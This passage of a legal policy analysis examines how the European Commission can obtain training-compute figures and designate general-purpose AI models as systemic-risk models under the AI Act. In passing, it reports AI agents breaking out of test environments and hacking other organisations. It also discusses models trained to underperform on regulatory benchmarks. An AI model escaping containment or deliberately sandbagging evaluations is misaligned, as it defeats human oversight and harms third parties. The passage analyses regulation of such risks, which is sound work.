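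If an evaluation shows that the model performs as well as the most advanced models, the Commission has evidence of the capabilities that the compute figure was supposed to indicate. If the model performs far worse, the Commission may decide against a long dispute over the missing figure.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, choosing them through an open call or directly from the scientific panel. The panel members' expertise includes compute measurement, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it has to consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, management or staff.

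It is less certain that the Commission has enough people for this work. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to the headline of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and they have many other risks to examine besides misreported compute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including on compute.

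### Measures and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to fulfil duties that it has neglected. If a provider's technical documentation has no compute figure, the Commission would most obviously tell it to complete the documentation. The Commission can also require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A Commission spokesperson said in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall over a missing number alone would be hard to defend as proportionate.

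The provider may be able to avoid a formal measure by making commitments. *Article 93, EU AI Act* lets the Commission make such commitments binding and close the matter. However, this option applies when the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to mitigate a systemic risk. It does not let the two sides settle on a compute figure, and a provider that denies being in the class would not want to use it.

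The Commission can fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds, including breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information, giving a false or incomplete answer, ignoring a measure and refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €40 million could be fined up to €15 million, more than a third of its turnover, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

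Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can use its powers to investigate before it opens proceedings. If it intends to impose a fine, it must first send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. The Commission sets deadlines for requests for information case by case, and the 21-day minimum does not apply to them. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline.

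If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings. It can reopen them if it based that decision on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A provider that avoids a fine by submitting a false compute figure could therefore still be fined if the real logs emerge later.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and if the breach is continuing, the five years begin only when it ends. Failing to notify the Commission of a model presumably counts as a continuing breach, in which case a provider cannot escape a fine by waiting five years. A request for information restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

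In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, and can keep a model off the market. It needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. An undisclosed compute figure might be evidence of the infringement, but the Commission would need other evidence of the risk.

### Trade secrets and the right to a defence

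A provider has good commercial reasons to resist these demands. Anyone who obtains a copy of its weights can run the model without paying to train it. Run configurations and synthetic data logs can reveal how the company gets better results from the same compute, and an outside expert who sees them may later work for a competitor.

To address these risks, the implementing regulation requires experts to commit to keeping what they see secret and to maintaining security protocols, which the Commission must assess before it appoints them. Providers can object to an expert, but an objection can lead to dismissal only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria, and even then the Commission may keep the expert. The 12-month check covers only an expert's past, so it does not stop the expert from joining a competitor afterwards.

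The Commission can ask a provider to mark the business secrets in a document and supply a version without them. If the provider does not, the Commission may treat the document as containing no secrets. Before disclosing anything the provider considers secret, the Commission must inform the provider, which has a week to object. These rules limit who else may see the document, but they do not allow the provider to withhold it from the Commission.

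The provider also wants a fair chance to defend itself. It can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document mentioned in the findings, with secrets blacked out, while a small group of its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full versions. This could matter a great deal in a compute dispute if the Commission estimated the provider's utilisation from a competitor's confidential data. The provider's own engineers might never see that data, so its outside experts would have to find any error.

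A provider might also object that it should not have to supply the evidence against itself. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can require a company to hand over facts and documents, even incriminating ones, but cannot make it give answers that amount to admitting an infringement. If the same rule applies to the AI Act, the Commission may ask how many GPU-hours a training run took, but it should be more careful about asking why the company hid the figure.

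### The first requests

Two days after the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* published an interview about them with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The requests covered two main areas:

- **Safety and security.** The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect a model against theft, by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety advice, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.
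- **Copyright and transparency.** More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not answered its informal questions.

Virkkunen did not say who received the safety questions. She said the Commission had not sent requests to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. The Commission was therefore still using the informal route after enforcement began, and a company that cooperated could avoid a formal demand for a while.

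None of these accounts mentions training compute. Mätzler says the extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models concern Article 55, while the duties to notify the Commission and to document compute are in Articles 52 and 53. The Office may have asked about compute without this being made public, and Mätzler reports that it expected providers to have checked the criteria for systemic risk. But no public evidence shows that it has used its new powers to obtain a compute figure.

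The Office called its letter a "Simple request for information". EU competition law uses the same term, and under it a company can be fined for answering a simple request falsely but not for ignoring it. According to Euractiv, the Commission would similarly send a second request here before fining a provider that had not answered the first. But Article 101 makes no such distinction, and its wording would allow a fine for ignoring the first request.

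The Commission went further in October, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the subjects of the requests, which again do not include compute: every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects in the EU, and the changes the companies had made since.

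Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. Bloomberg's sources expected it to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission had thus spent about two months on requests and replies without opening proceedings, even though the case was urgent and involved two of the best-known companies. A dispute over a compute figure would probably have lower priority.

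Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. A provider could use the same argument to withhold its training records, but the argument would be weaker. The duty to notify can arise before pre-training begins, so the Commission could hardly enforce it without looking at what happens before release.

The EU has also been slow to get access to models. Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model before the Commission's powers began in August. Virkkunen said then that access would become mandatory once they did. According to Cornelißen's timeline, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 10 September. If that is when access began, it took more than five weeks even though Anthropic had offered it. There is no sign that either company acted under an Article 92 decision,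 so nobody yet knows how long the Commission would need to get access from a provider that refuses.

### Providers outside the EU

Many of the largest providers are based in the United States or China. Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it puts a model on the market there. The representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation for the AI Office for ten years, and the Office can contact the representative instead of the provider. Since the documentation includes training compute, the representative should have the figure even if the provider has never published it.

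The representative's file would be less useful in a dispute, because it contains the provider's own compute total while the logs needed to check that total remain with the provider. An open-source model outside the systemic-risk class needs no representative, so the Commission may have to write to a company that keeps no documentation and has no office in the EU.

It may also be hard to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe. The Commission's strongest means of putting pressure on such a company is its power under Article 93 to restrict access to the EU market. That threat is serious for a provider that earns money from European users, but less so for a developer that has published its model's weights, because people can keep using the copies they have downloaded.

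### Models from before August 2025

The Commission cannot yet enforce the duties for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, because their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Until then, such a provider may truthfully answer that it has not drawn up its technical documentation. The Commission would also find it harder to call the training logs "necessary" for assessing compliance with duties that are not yet due. But it can check whether the provider is entitled to the extra time. Later versions share the deadline only if they come from the same large pre-training run, so the Commission could ask when that run took place, which releases came from it and when the first of them reached the EU. To answer, the provider would need some of the same records that are used to calculate training compute.

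The extra time also increases the risk of losing evidence. By August 2027, logs from a 2024 training run may be three years old, and engineers may have left or changed cloud companies. A provider that expects a dispute would benefit from saving the records now, particularly if they show that its model is below the threshold.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also uses a training-compute threshold, but sets it at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be presumed to have high-impact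 capabilities in the EU but would fall outside the Californian law. By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are also below California's threshold. As enacted, SB 53 does not require developers to report their compute to the state, and it has no equivalent of Article 91. If California's attorney general doubted a developer's count, the office would have to use its general subpoena power or sue and seek the logs through the court. A court could impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which for a large developer is far below the EU's maximum.

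## Designating a model without a proven compute figure

The Commission can decide to give a model systemic-risk status even if it asks the provider for training logs and receives none, or receives logs that leave the total compute in doubt. The Act provides for two kinds of designation, which require different evidence.

### What the Commission has to prove

Article 52(1) deals with a model that its provider should have reported. If the Commission learns of a model "presenting systemic risks of which it has not been notified", the Commission may designate that model. Article 52(4) covers a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII, even if its provider has done nothing wrong.

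| | Failure to notify, Article 52(1) | Equivalence, Article 52(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission has to show | The model has high-impact capabilities and its provider did not report it | The model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, in light of Annex XIII |
| Role of the compute figure | Above 10^25 FLOP, the presumption applies | One criterion among seven |
| Duties run from | The day the model met the condition | The day the Commission informs the provider |
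| Fine for not having notified | Possible | No |

The European Commission reads Article 52(1) as applying when a provider has breached its duty to notify. Under the guidelines, a provider that trained its own model must notify only if the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. On this reading, the Commission has to prove that the model exceeded this threshold. The Act's wording is broader and mentions neither a breach nor an amount of compute, so the Commission could argue that proof of high-impact capabilities is enough. But a provider could reply that, under the guidelines, companies below the threshold had nothing to report.

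Designation for failure to notify also requires a date, because the duties apply from the day the model met the condition. The date is easy to estimate for a very large model. A cluster of 100,000 H100s passes 10^25 FLOP in under four days, so even an estimate wrong by a factor of two moves the date by less than a week. A model that finished at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP passed the threshold near the end of its training, and the Commission could hardly determine the day without the training logs.

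Designating a model for equivalence is therefore easier when the compute figure is missing. The drawback for the Commission is that the provider has no systemic-risk duties for the period before the decision. Article 52 does not appear to stop the Commission from designating a model for equivalence first and pursuing the failure to notify later, if the logs emerge.

### The seven criteria

*Annex XIII* lists the criteria the Commission must consider when deciding whether a model is equivalent. It does not weight these criteria or set a minimum number that a model must meet.

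| Criterion | Can outsiders observe it? |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Yes for open-weight models, otherwise only by estimate |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Seldom, beyond what the provider's public summary reveals |
| (c) Training compute, in FLOP or indicated by other variables | Usually only by estimate |
| (d) Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each | Yes |
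| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Largely, for anyone who can use the model |
| (f) Reach in the EU market | No, the provider holds the customer records |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Only if the provider publishes it |

Criteria (a) to (c) describe how the provider made the model, and a company that keeps its compute secret usually keeps the other two secret too. Criteria (d) and (e) describe what the model can do, which the European Commission can test for itself. These two criteria may matter most for recent chatbots. In its preliminary guidance on AI agents, the Commission considers that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" for designation.

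Under criterion (c), a combination of other variables, such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training, can replace an exact count of operations. The example model from the earlier sections trained on 8,000 H100s for 45 days, which would have used about 12 gigawatt-hours of electricity, including cooling and other equipment. Someone who knew only the energy figure and the type of chip could infer about 8.7 million chip-hours, and from those roughly 9 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

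That range would not be enough to trigger the presumption in Article 51(2), because part of it lies below the threshold. It is still useful under Annex XIII, where compute is only one of seven criteria and it matters much less whether the model is above or below the threshold. The Commission could conclude that the model was trained on about the same scale as other models near 10^25 FLOP, and consider this alongside what it knows about the model's performance.

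### Ten thousand business users

Under criterion (f), a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once it has been made available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

The figure counts only businesses. A chatbot with 20 million private users and 3,000 business customers would fall short of it, although the private users could count under criterion (g), which sets no number. The Act also leaves some doubt about who is a registered business user. A company that pays for API access to the model plainly seems to be one, but it is less clear whether the Commission should count a company whose staff use the chatbot on a business subscription.

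Meeting the figure establishes that a model has high impact through its reach, but does not by itself put the model in the systemic-risk class. The Commission still has to decide whether the model as a whole is equivalent to the most advanced ones.

Whether reach alone could justify designation is disputed. Article 51(1)(b) refers to equivalent "capabilities or an impact", which suggests that it could. But the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and a widely used model of modest ability may lack these capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure reach and points to risks that grow with use, such as the effects of a model's biases. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) see no good reason why large-scale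 manipulation, discrimination or false output should be systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. They conclude that the Act's definition is too narrow and think Annex XIII remains tied to it.

This matters for the small models behind many free chatbots. Suppose the distilled mini with 4 × 10^24 FLOP from the earlier example is a separate model and has 50,000 business users in the EU. Its reach is beyond doubt, but a designation based on reach alone would be vulnerable in court. The case would be much stronger if the mini also scored close to the leading models.

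### Measuring capability directly

Without establishing a model's training compute, the Commission could test whether its capabilities match those of the best models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a method, developed for the Joint Research Centre, that combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score and compares it with the score of a reference model that the regulator chooses.

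The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combination of scores that best accounts for the differences between models. Using more than 30 models and four benchmarks, they arrived at these weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | Difficult science | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
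| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

To get a model's score, the regulator multiplies each of the four results, as a fraction between 0 and 1, by its weight, adds the products and subtracts 5.25. The threshold is 0.99 with OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustrative reference model.

Under this method, the tests would be run in stages to save money. Models that score below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro are eliminated first, then those that score below 40 percent on GPQA-diamond or 45 percent on MATH-level-5. A model with 65, 45, 50 and 85 percent on the four benchmarks would pass both early stages, but its overall score of 0.74 is too low for it to be classed as having high-impact capabilities. If it had 55 percent on GPQA-diamond instead of 45, its overall score would be 1.07, which is high enough.

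The method needs regular updating. The highest possible score is 4.90, and once the leading models get nearly everything right, their scores are too close to distinguish them. Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected in 2025 that HumanEval had reached this point. They recommended replacing such benchmarks and resetting the threshold every six months, and wanted to add tests of agents that write and repair software. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, is far too weak to represent the most advanced models of December 2026.

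### A comparison on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives a more current comparison. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, beating the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in points can be roughly converted into time.

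The table applies three possible standards to three imaginary models with undisclosed compute. The strictest requires a model to match the record, and the middle one requires it to match GPT-6 Astra. The loosest accepts any model within 14 points of the record, or about a year behind it.

| Model's score | Time behind the record | Equals 174? | Equals 169? | At least 160? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 171 | About 3 months | No | Yes | Yes |
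| 165 | About 8 months | No | No | Yes |
| 155 | About 16 months | No | No | No |

The strictest standard cannot be right, because it would mean that GPT-6 Astra lost its high-impact capabilities on the day Claude Fable 5.2 came out, and because the Act refers to the most advanced "models" in the plural. A group of leading models must count, but the Act does not define the group's size. The model at 171 is a strong candidate for designation on almost any reading, and the model at 155 is a weak one. Whether the model at 165 should be designated depends on a choice that the Commission has not yet made public.

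A designation based on an index score also needs a recent score, because a model that scores 165 and never improves will be 23 points behind in a year if the frontier keeps advancing at the same pace. The provider could object if the Commission compared an old model with the leaders of an earlier year.

Scores also depend on how testers treat refusals. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes when it tested for dangerous abilities, because it assumed the model could have done the task. A model that completes 40 of 100 such tasks, refuses 50 and fails 10 would score 90 percent under OpenAI's rule and 40 percent if refusals counted as failures. A provider that wanted to stay out of the systemic-risk class would prefer the second rule.

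A provider could go further and train its model to do badly on the chosen tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues think the damage to the company's reputation would discourage this, since developers use the same benchmarks to advertise. They would let the regulator's results override the provider's if the regulator used the same method and got substantially better results. The Commission can make that check because it has a right of access to models.

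None of these measures has official status, since the Commission does not appear to have adopted any benchmarks by delegated act yet. Hobbhahn and colleagues also leave open whether their method is a suitable legal tool for classification. The Commission can still use benchmarks as evidence, as Annex XIII requires, but it has to justify its choice of test and cut-off in each decision.

### Is compute still a useful proxy?

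The first argument against the threshold is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same capabilities with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates this efficiency gain at about sixfold a year. If that rate had held since the Act came into force in August 2024, a developer in December 2026 could match a 2024 model trained with 10^25 FLOP using about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is barely above the amount at which the Commission treats a model as general-purpose.

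Compute at the frontier has grown as well. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 94 times the threshold. The 10^25 threshold is therefore too high to catch every model with the capabilities that worried legislators in 2024, and too low to pick out the leading models of 2026. Raising or lowering it would make one of these problems worse.

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues considered reasons to lower or raise the compute threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, while regulators' limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with a given level of capability are reasons to raise it. They favoured 10^26 FLOP because they think compute works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Epoch AI had already counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025.

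That advice now has one drawback. By Kaplan's account, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 would fall below the higher threshold, so the Commission would have to designate them one at a time. Erben and colleagues also suggested a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, that would be about 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP today, but the legal threshold would then depend on an outsider's guess about an undisclosed figure.

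Other critics object to relying on a single number at all. The think tank CERRE (2025) described the "unidimensional" thresholds as a significant departure from the Act's original approach, which was based on how companies use an AI system. Hacker and colleagues warn that the threshold can miss smaller systems embedded in critical infrastructure and catch large models that few people depend on. Their concern is harm to society, but compute was only ever meant to indicate capability, so a better measure of capability would not solve the problem they describe.

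There are still good reasons to keep the compute threshold. A provider can calculate compute before training starts, but benchmarks require a trained model. A company could also train a model to fail a benchmark, while building a leading model under current methods takes a great deal of compute. Compute also tracks spending, so the duty to report falls mainly on companies that can afford it. Erben and colleagues accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because models now do more of their computation while answering. They still rate compute above the alternatives for predicting capability before release.

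The choice also depends on how easily someone can correct a mistake. A provider has both the evidence and the motive to contest the classification of a model that is no longer near the frontier, but it has no reason to come forward about a leading model that falls below the threshold, so the Commission has to find that model itself. This favours keeping a fairly low threshold as a trigger for reporting and using capability tests to decide which reported models need close attention. The Commission therefore also has to designate strong models below the threshold, or the duties will not apply to them at all.

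### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can also learn of such models from the scientific panel, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic-risk classification. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that an alert can lead to requests for information, evaluations or designation.

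The standard is suspicion, so the panel does not have to prove a model's compute. A credible outside estimate or surprisingly high benchmark scores could be enough. The alert must name a contact at the provider and give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the procedure for alerts. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its investigative powers or close the alert. The Office can ask for more information before the two weeks start. If the panel wants to see the provider's records before voting, a member working on a task for the panel can ask for an information request to be sent to the provider. This needs the support of a third of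 the members, or 20 if all seats are filled.

An alert does not bind the Commission. It is useful mainly because it requires the AI Office to consider a particular model by a deadline.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models between August 2025 and August 2026, before it gained its full powers. But the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's members only on 1 June 2026, so the panel could not issue alerts for the first ten months of that period.

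There is no public record of any alert, but the panel may have issued one. The regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but does not expressly mention alerts. An alert about an unreported model would probably contain information that the provider considers secret.

### The proposal to designate ESM3

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) propose designating ESM3 below the threshold. ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins and predict their structure and function, not a chatbot. Qureshi and colleagues argue that such a model could help someone develop a biological weapon. They divide the work into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier.

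They find that the Act does not clearly cover ESM3 today. Only a general-purpose model can have systemic-risk status, and the Commission's test for one is whether it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins. As a short-term remedy, they propose that the Commission read "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate ESM3 as having capabilities or impact equivalent to those of a high-impact model. They note that Annex XIII expressly lists biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs.

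Their compute figure needs correcting. They report that the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. The standard formula gives

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP,

which is about 165 times less. The same calculation for the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, gives 4.5 × 10^23, or 9 × 10^23 if the model saw each token twice. The published figure therefore almost certainly belongs to the largest version.

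The mistake weakens the argument because Qureshi and colleagues focus on the smallest version, which anyone can download. Its training compute is about one-fifteenth of the Commission's 10^23 FLOP indicator for general-purpose models, though they believe it is ten times the indicator. The largest version does exceed the indicator, but people can use it only through the developer's API, which filters requests for safety.

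The language test in the guidelines is only indicative, so failing it does not rule out models like ESM3. Such a model can still, exceptionally, be general-purpose if it shows significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission could therefore designate ESM3 without rewriting the guidelines, if it were satisfied that designing proteins, predicting their structure and describing their function are distinct enough. In this respect, the legal case for designating such models is stronger than its supporters suggest when they treat the test as a bar.

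The weakest step is showing that ESM3 is a general-purpose model. Its tasks all concern proteins, and the guidelines exclude models that do only a narrow set of things well, such as weather models. Even if ESM3 passed, the Commission would have to show that it is equivalent to the most advanced general-purpose models. Annex XIII helps because criterion (d) refers to the state of the art for each type of input and output, and Qureshi and colleagues cite peer-reviewed work that presents ESM3 as a leading model for protein design. Their evidence of danger is thinner, since they describe their ratings of the seven steps as subjective and have not tested them. They also cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the risk.

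Designating the largest version of ESM3 would be defensible but open to challenge. The case for the downloadable version is much weaker on compute, and the Commission could not recall the copies that people already have. A chatbot's model would more easily qualify as general-purpose than ESM3, because it generates language and handles many kinds of task. The Commission would only have to argue that it is equivalent to the leading models.

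### Basing a decision on outside estimates

Article 52(1) allows the Commission to act when it "becomes aware" of an unreported model, and does not restrict the source of that information. Annex XIII allows estimates. The Act therefore does not prevent the Commission from using figures from Epoch AI or another third party, but EU law sets conditions on how it reaches and explains its decision.

Under Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the Commission must give reasons for its decisions and hear a company before taking a measure that would adversely affect it. The guidelines apply these duties to providers who contest their classification, giving them a draft of the decision and access to the file. The guidelines describe no such steps for designation, and the July 2026 procedural regulation covers only evaluations and fines. The Charter still applies, so a provider facing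 designation should expect a similar hearing.

At the hearing, a provider that has not disclosed its training compute can best answer an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP by producing logs that show a lower figure, which would also give the Commission the number it was looking for. If the provider withholds the logs, the estimate remains unrebutted. The Act does not treat silence as proof that a model is above the threshold, but a provider that withholds the only better evidence will find it harder to persuade a court that the estimate was unreasonable.

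The General Court took a similar approach in *Zalando* (2025), a case under the Digital Services Act. Zalando argued that the Commission had counted too many users when it designated the company's service. Because Zalando could not separate the users who saw other sellers' offers from those who did not, the court allowed the Commission to count them all. The Digital Services Act gives the Commission more explicit freedom in choosing its data than the AI Act does, but the case suggests that a company gains little from being unable to supply a figure that only it could produce.

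EU courts usually leave complex technical judgements to the Commission, but they still examine the evidence. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. An outside estimate of training compute would have to meet that standard, so the Commission would need to know how the researchers made it and how wrong it could be.

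The estimated training compute of a model like GPT-6 Astra is almost 100 times the threshold, which would probably be enough evidence to designate the model if its provider had failed to notify the Commission. An estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP derived from benchmark scores would not be enough.

The Commission would do better to use those scores directly. Converting them into a compute estimate adds a large error, and the estimate would then be used to presume capability, which the scores already measure. Under Article 52(4), the Commission can present the scores as evidence of capability, support them with its own tests, and mention the compute estimate only as a further indication. The provider would then have to explain why a model that performs like the leading models is not equivalent to them, and keeping its compute secret would not help.

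### Designations and the public list

As far as the public record shows, the Commission had not designated any model by early December 2026, on either ground.

The public list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires does not appear to exist. The provision sets no date for the first version, so the Commission may not consider itself late, although the duties for these models have applied since August 2025. Mätzler reports that the Commission sent extra questions to providers of such models, so it must have some list for internal use.

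Protecting trade secrets could justify omitting from the Commission's list a model still in training, whose existence may be confidential, but it is hard to see how it could justify omitting the name of a model that millions of Europeans already use through a chatbot. Until the Commission publishes the list, the public cannot look up whether the provider has notified the Commission of the model, persuaded it that the presumption is wrong, or never reported the model.

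## How a provider can contest the classification

A provider can dispute how much compute went into its model, how capable the model is, or whether it presents a systemic risk. These arguments have different legal bases, and the same party does not bear the burden of proof in all three.

| What the provider argues | Legal basis | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Training took no more than 10^25 FLOP | The presumption in Article 51(2) does not apply | The Commission has to show that it took more |
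| Training took more, but the model cannot match the most advanced models | Rebuttal under Article 52(2) | The provider |
| The model can match them, but presents no systemic risk | Rebuttal under Article 52(2) | The provider |

A provider that argues about compute is denying that the presumption applies, rather than rebutting it. The provider of the example model could make this argument if half of its synthetic data came from a genuine failed experiment. The Commission could still designate the model under Article 52(4) if the model were capable enough.

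### Arguments about capability and risk

Systemic risks are by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, so the European Commission accepts that a model without such capabilities does not present such risks. But Article 52(2) fits this argument awkwardly, because it covers a model that "meets the condition" in Article 51(1)(a), which is having high-impact capabilities. Read literally, it would help only a provider whose model has those capabilities but does not present systemic risks.

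In the Commission's view, the systemic-risk duties end only when it tells the provider that it has accepted the provider's arguments. A provider could reply that a model without high-impact capabilities never met the condition for classification, so the duties never arose. This would be a reasonable defence against a fine for neglecting them while the Commission was deciding.

A provider that admits its model is among the most capable has a much harder case. It has to show that the model presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics", and the Commission does not accept safety measures as such a characteristic. If a company has trained its chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons, the refusals count towards its duty to mitigate risk, but they don't earn it an exemption because the underlying model still poses the risk.

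A dispute over a chatbot's model will almost always be about capability, because the provider has few other arguments. The Act's definition covers risks that arise from a model's reach as well as risks of foreseeable harm, so a provider would have to rule out both. Having few users addresses only the risks from reach, and the European Commission might treat restricted access as another safety measure. In its published answers to common questions, the Commission allows for models that present no systemic risk "for other reasons" but gives no example.

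### Filing the arguments

A provider may present its arguments "with its notification", which is due within two weeks. In the earlier example, the company has to notify the Commission by 15 March and starts pre-training on 20 March. It will have no benchmark results for the finished model until May at the earliest, so on 15 March it can offer only forecasts.

The European Commission accepts forecasts, including ones based on scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller models to predict how a larger one will perform. It expects the provider to include whatever it knows about the model's actual or expected capabilities, and strongly advises it to add anything else that may affect them, such as

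- the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training examples;
- how the provider selected and processed the data, and how it trained the model;
- the types of input and output, the tools the model will use and how much text it can take in at once.

The provider has the burden of proof, so uncertainty in its forecast counts against it. Suppose the provider expects its model to score 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, give or take 6 points. A score of 152 would put the model about 19 months behind the record of 174, and 164 would put it about nine months behind. The Commission could reasonably base its decision on the score of 164.

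If the Commission intends to reject a provider's arguments, it sends the provider a draft decision, hears its response and gives it access to the file, except for confidential material. The Commission must explain in its final decision why it accepted or rejected the arguments.

Article 52 and the guidelines set no deadline for this decision and no period for the provider to answer the draft. The 21-day minimum in the July 2026 regulation applies only to proceedings that may end in a fine. The Act may still guarantee the provider some time to respond, because under Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024), model providers have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. In its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), the technology industry association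 CCIA Europe cites Article 18(3) as the source of a right to a hearing. That provision gives a business at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases. But it was written for measures against products, and the Commission could dispute that it covers a classification decision.

Filing arguments does not suspend any duties, so the model stays in the systemic-risk class in the meantime. The AI Office can check the provider's claims itself, using its power to evaluate such models.

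If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially, or when the information the Commission relied on turns out to be substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The facts are most likely to change through further training, because an improved version from the same provider normally counts as the same model. After a new notification, the Commission may reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under Annex XIII, for example after the model has gained many business users.

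### A test from the Digital Markets Act

The AI Act requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model is an exception. According to the guidelines, these arguments must also "manifestly" call the presumption into question. That word comes from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), not from Article 52 of the AI Act. The DMA is a 2022 EU law that places special duties on "gatekeepers", the companies behind the largest digital platforms. The guidelines' sentence on the burden of proof also follows the DMA's preamble almost word for word.

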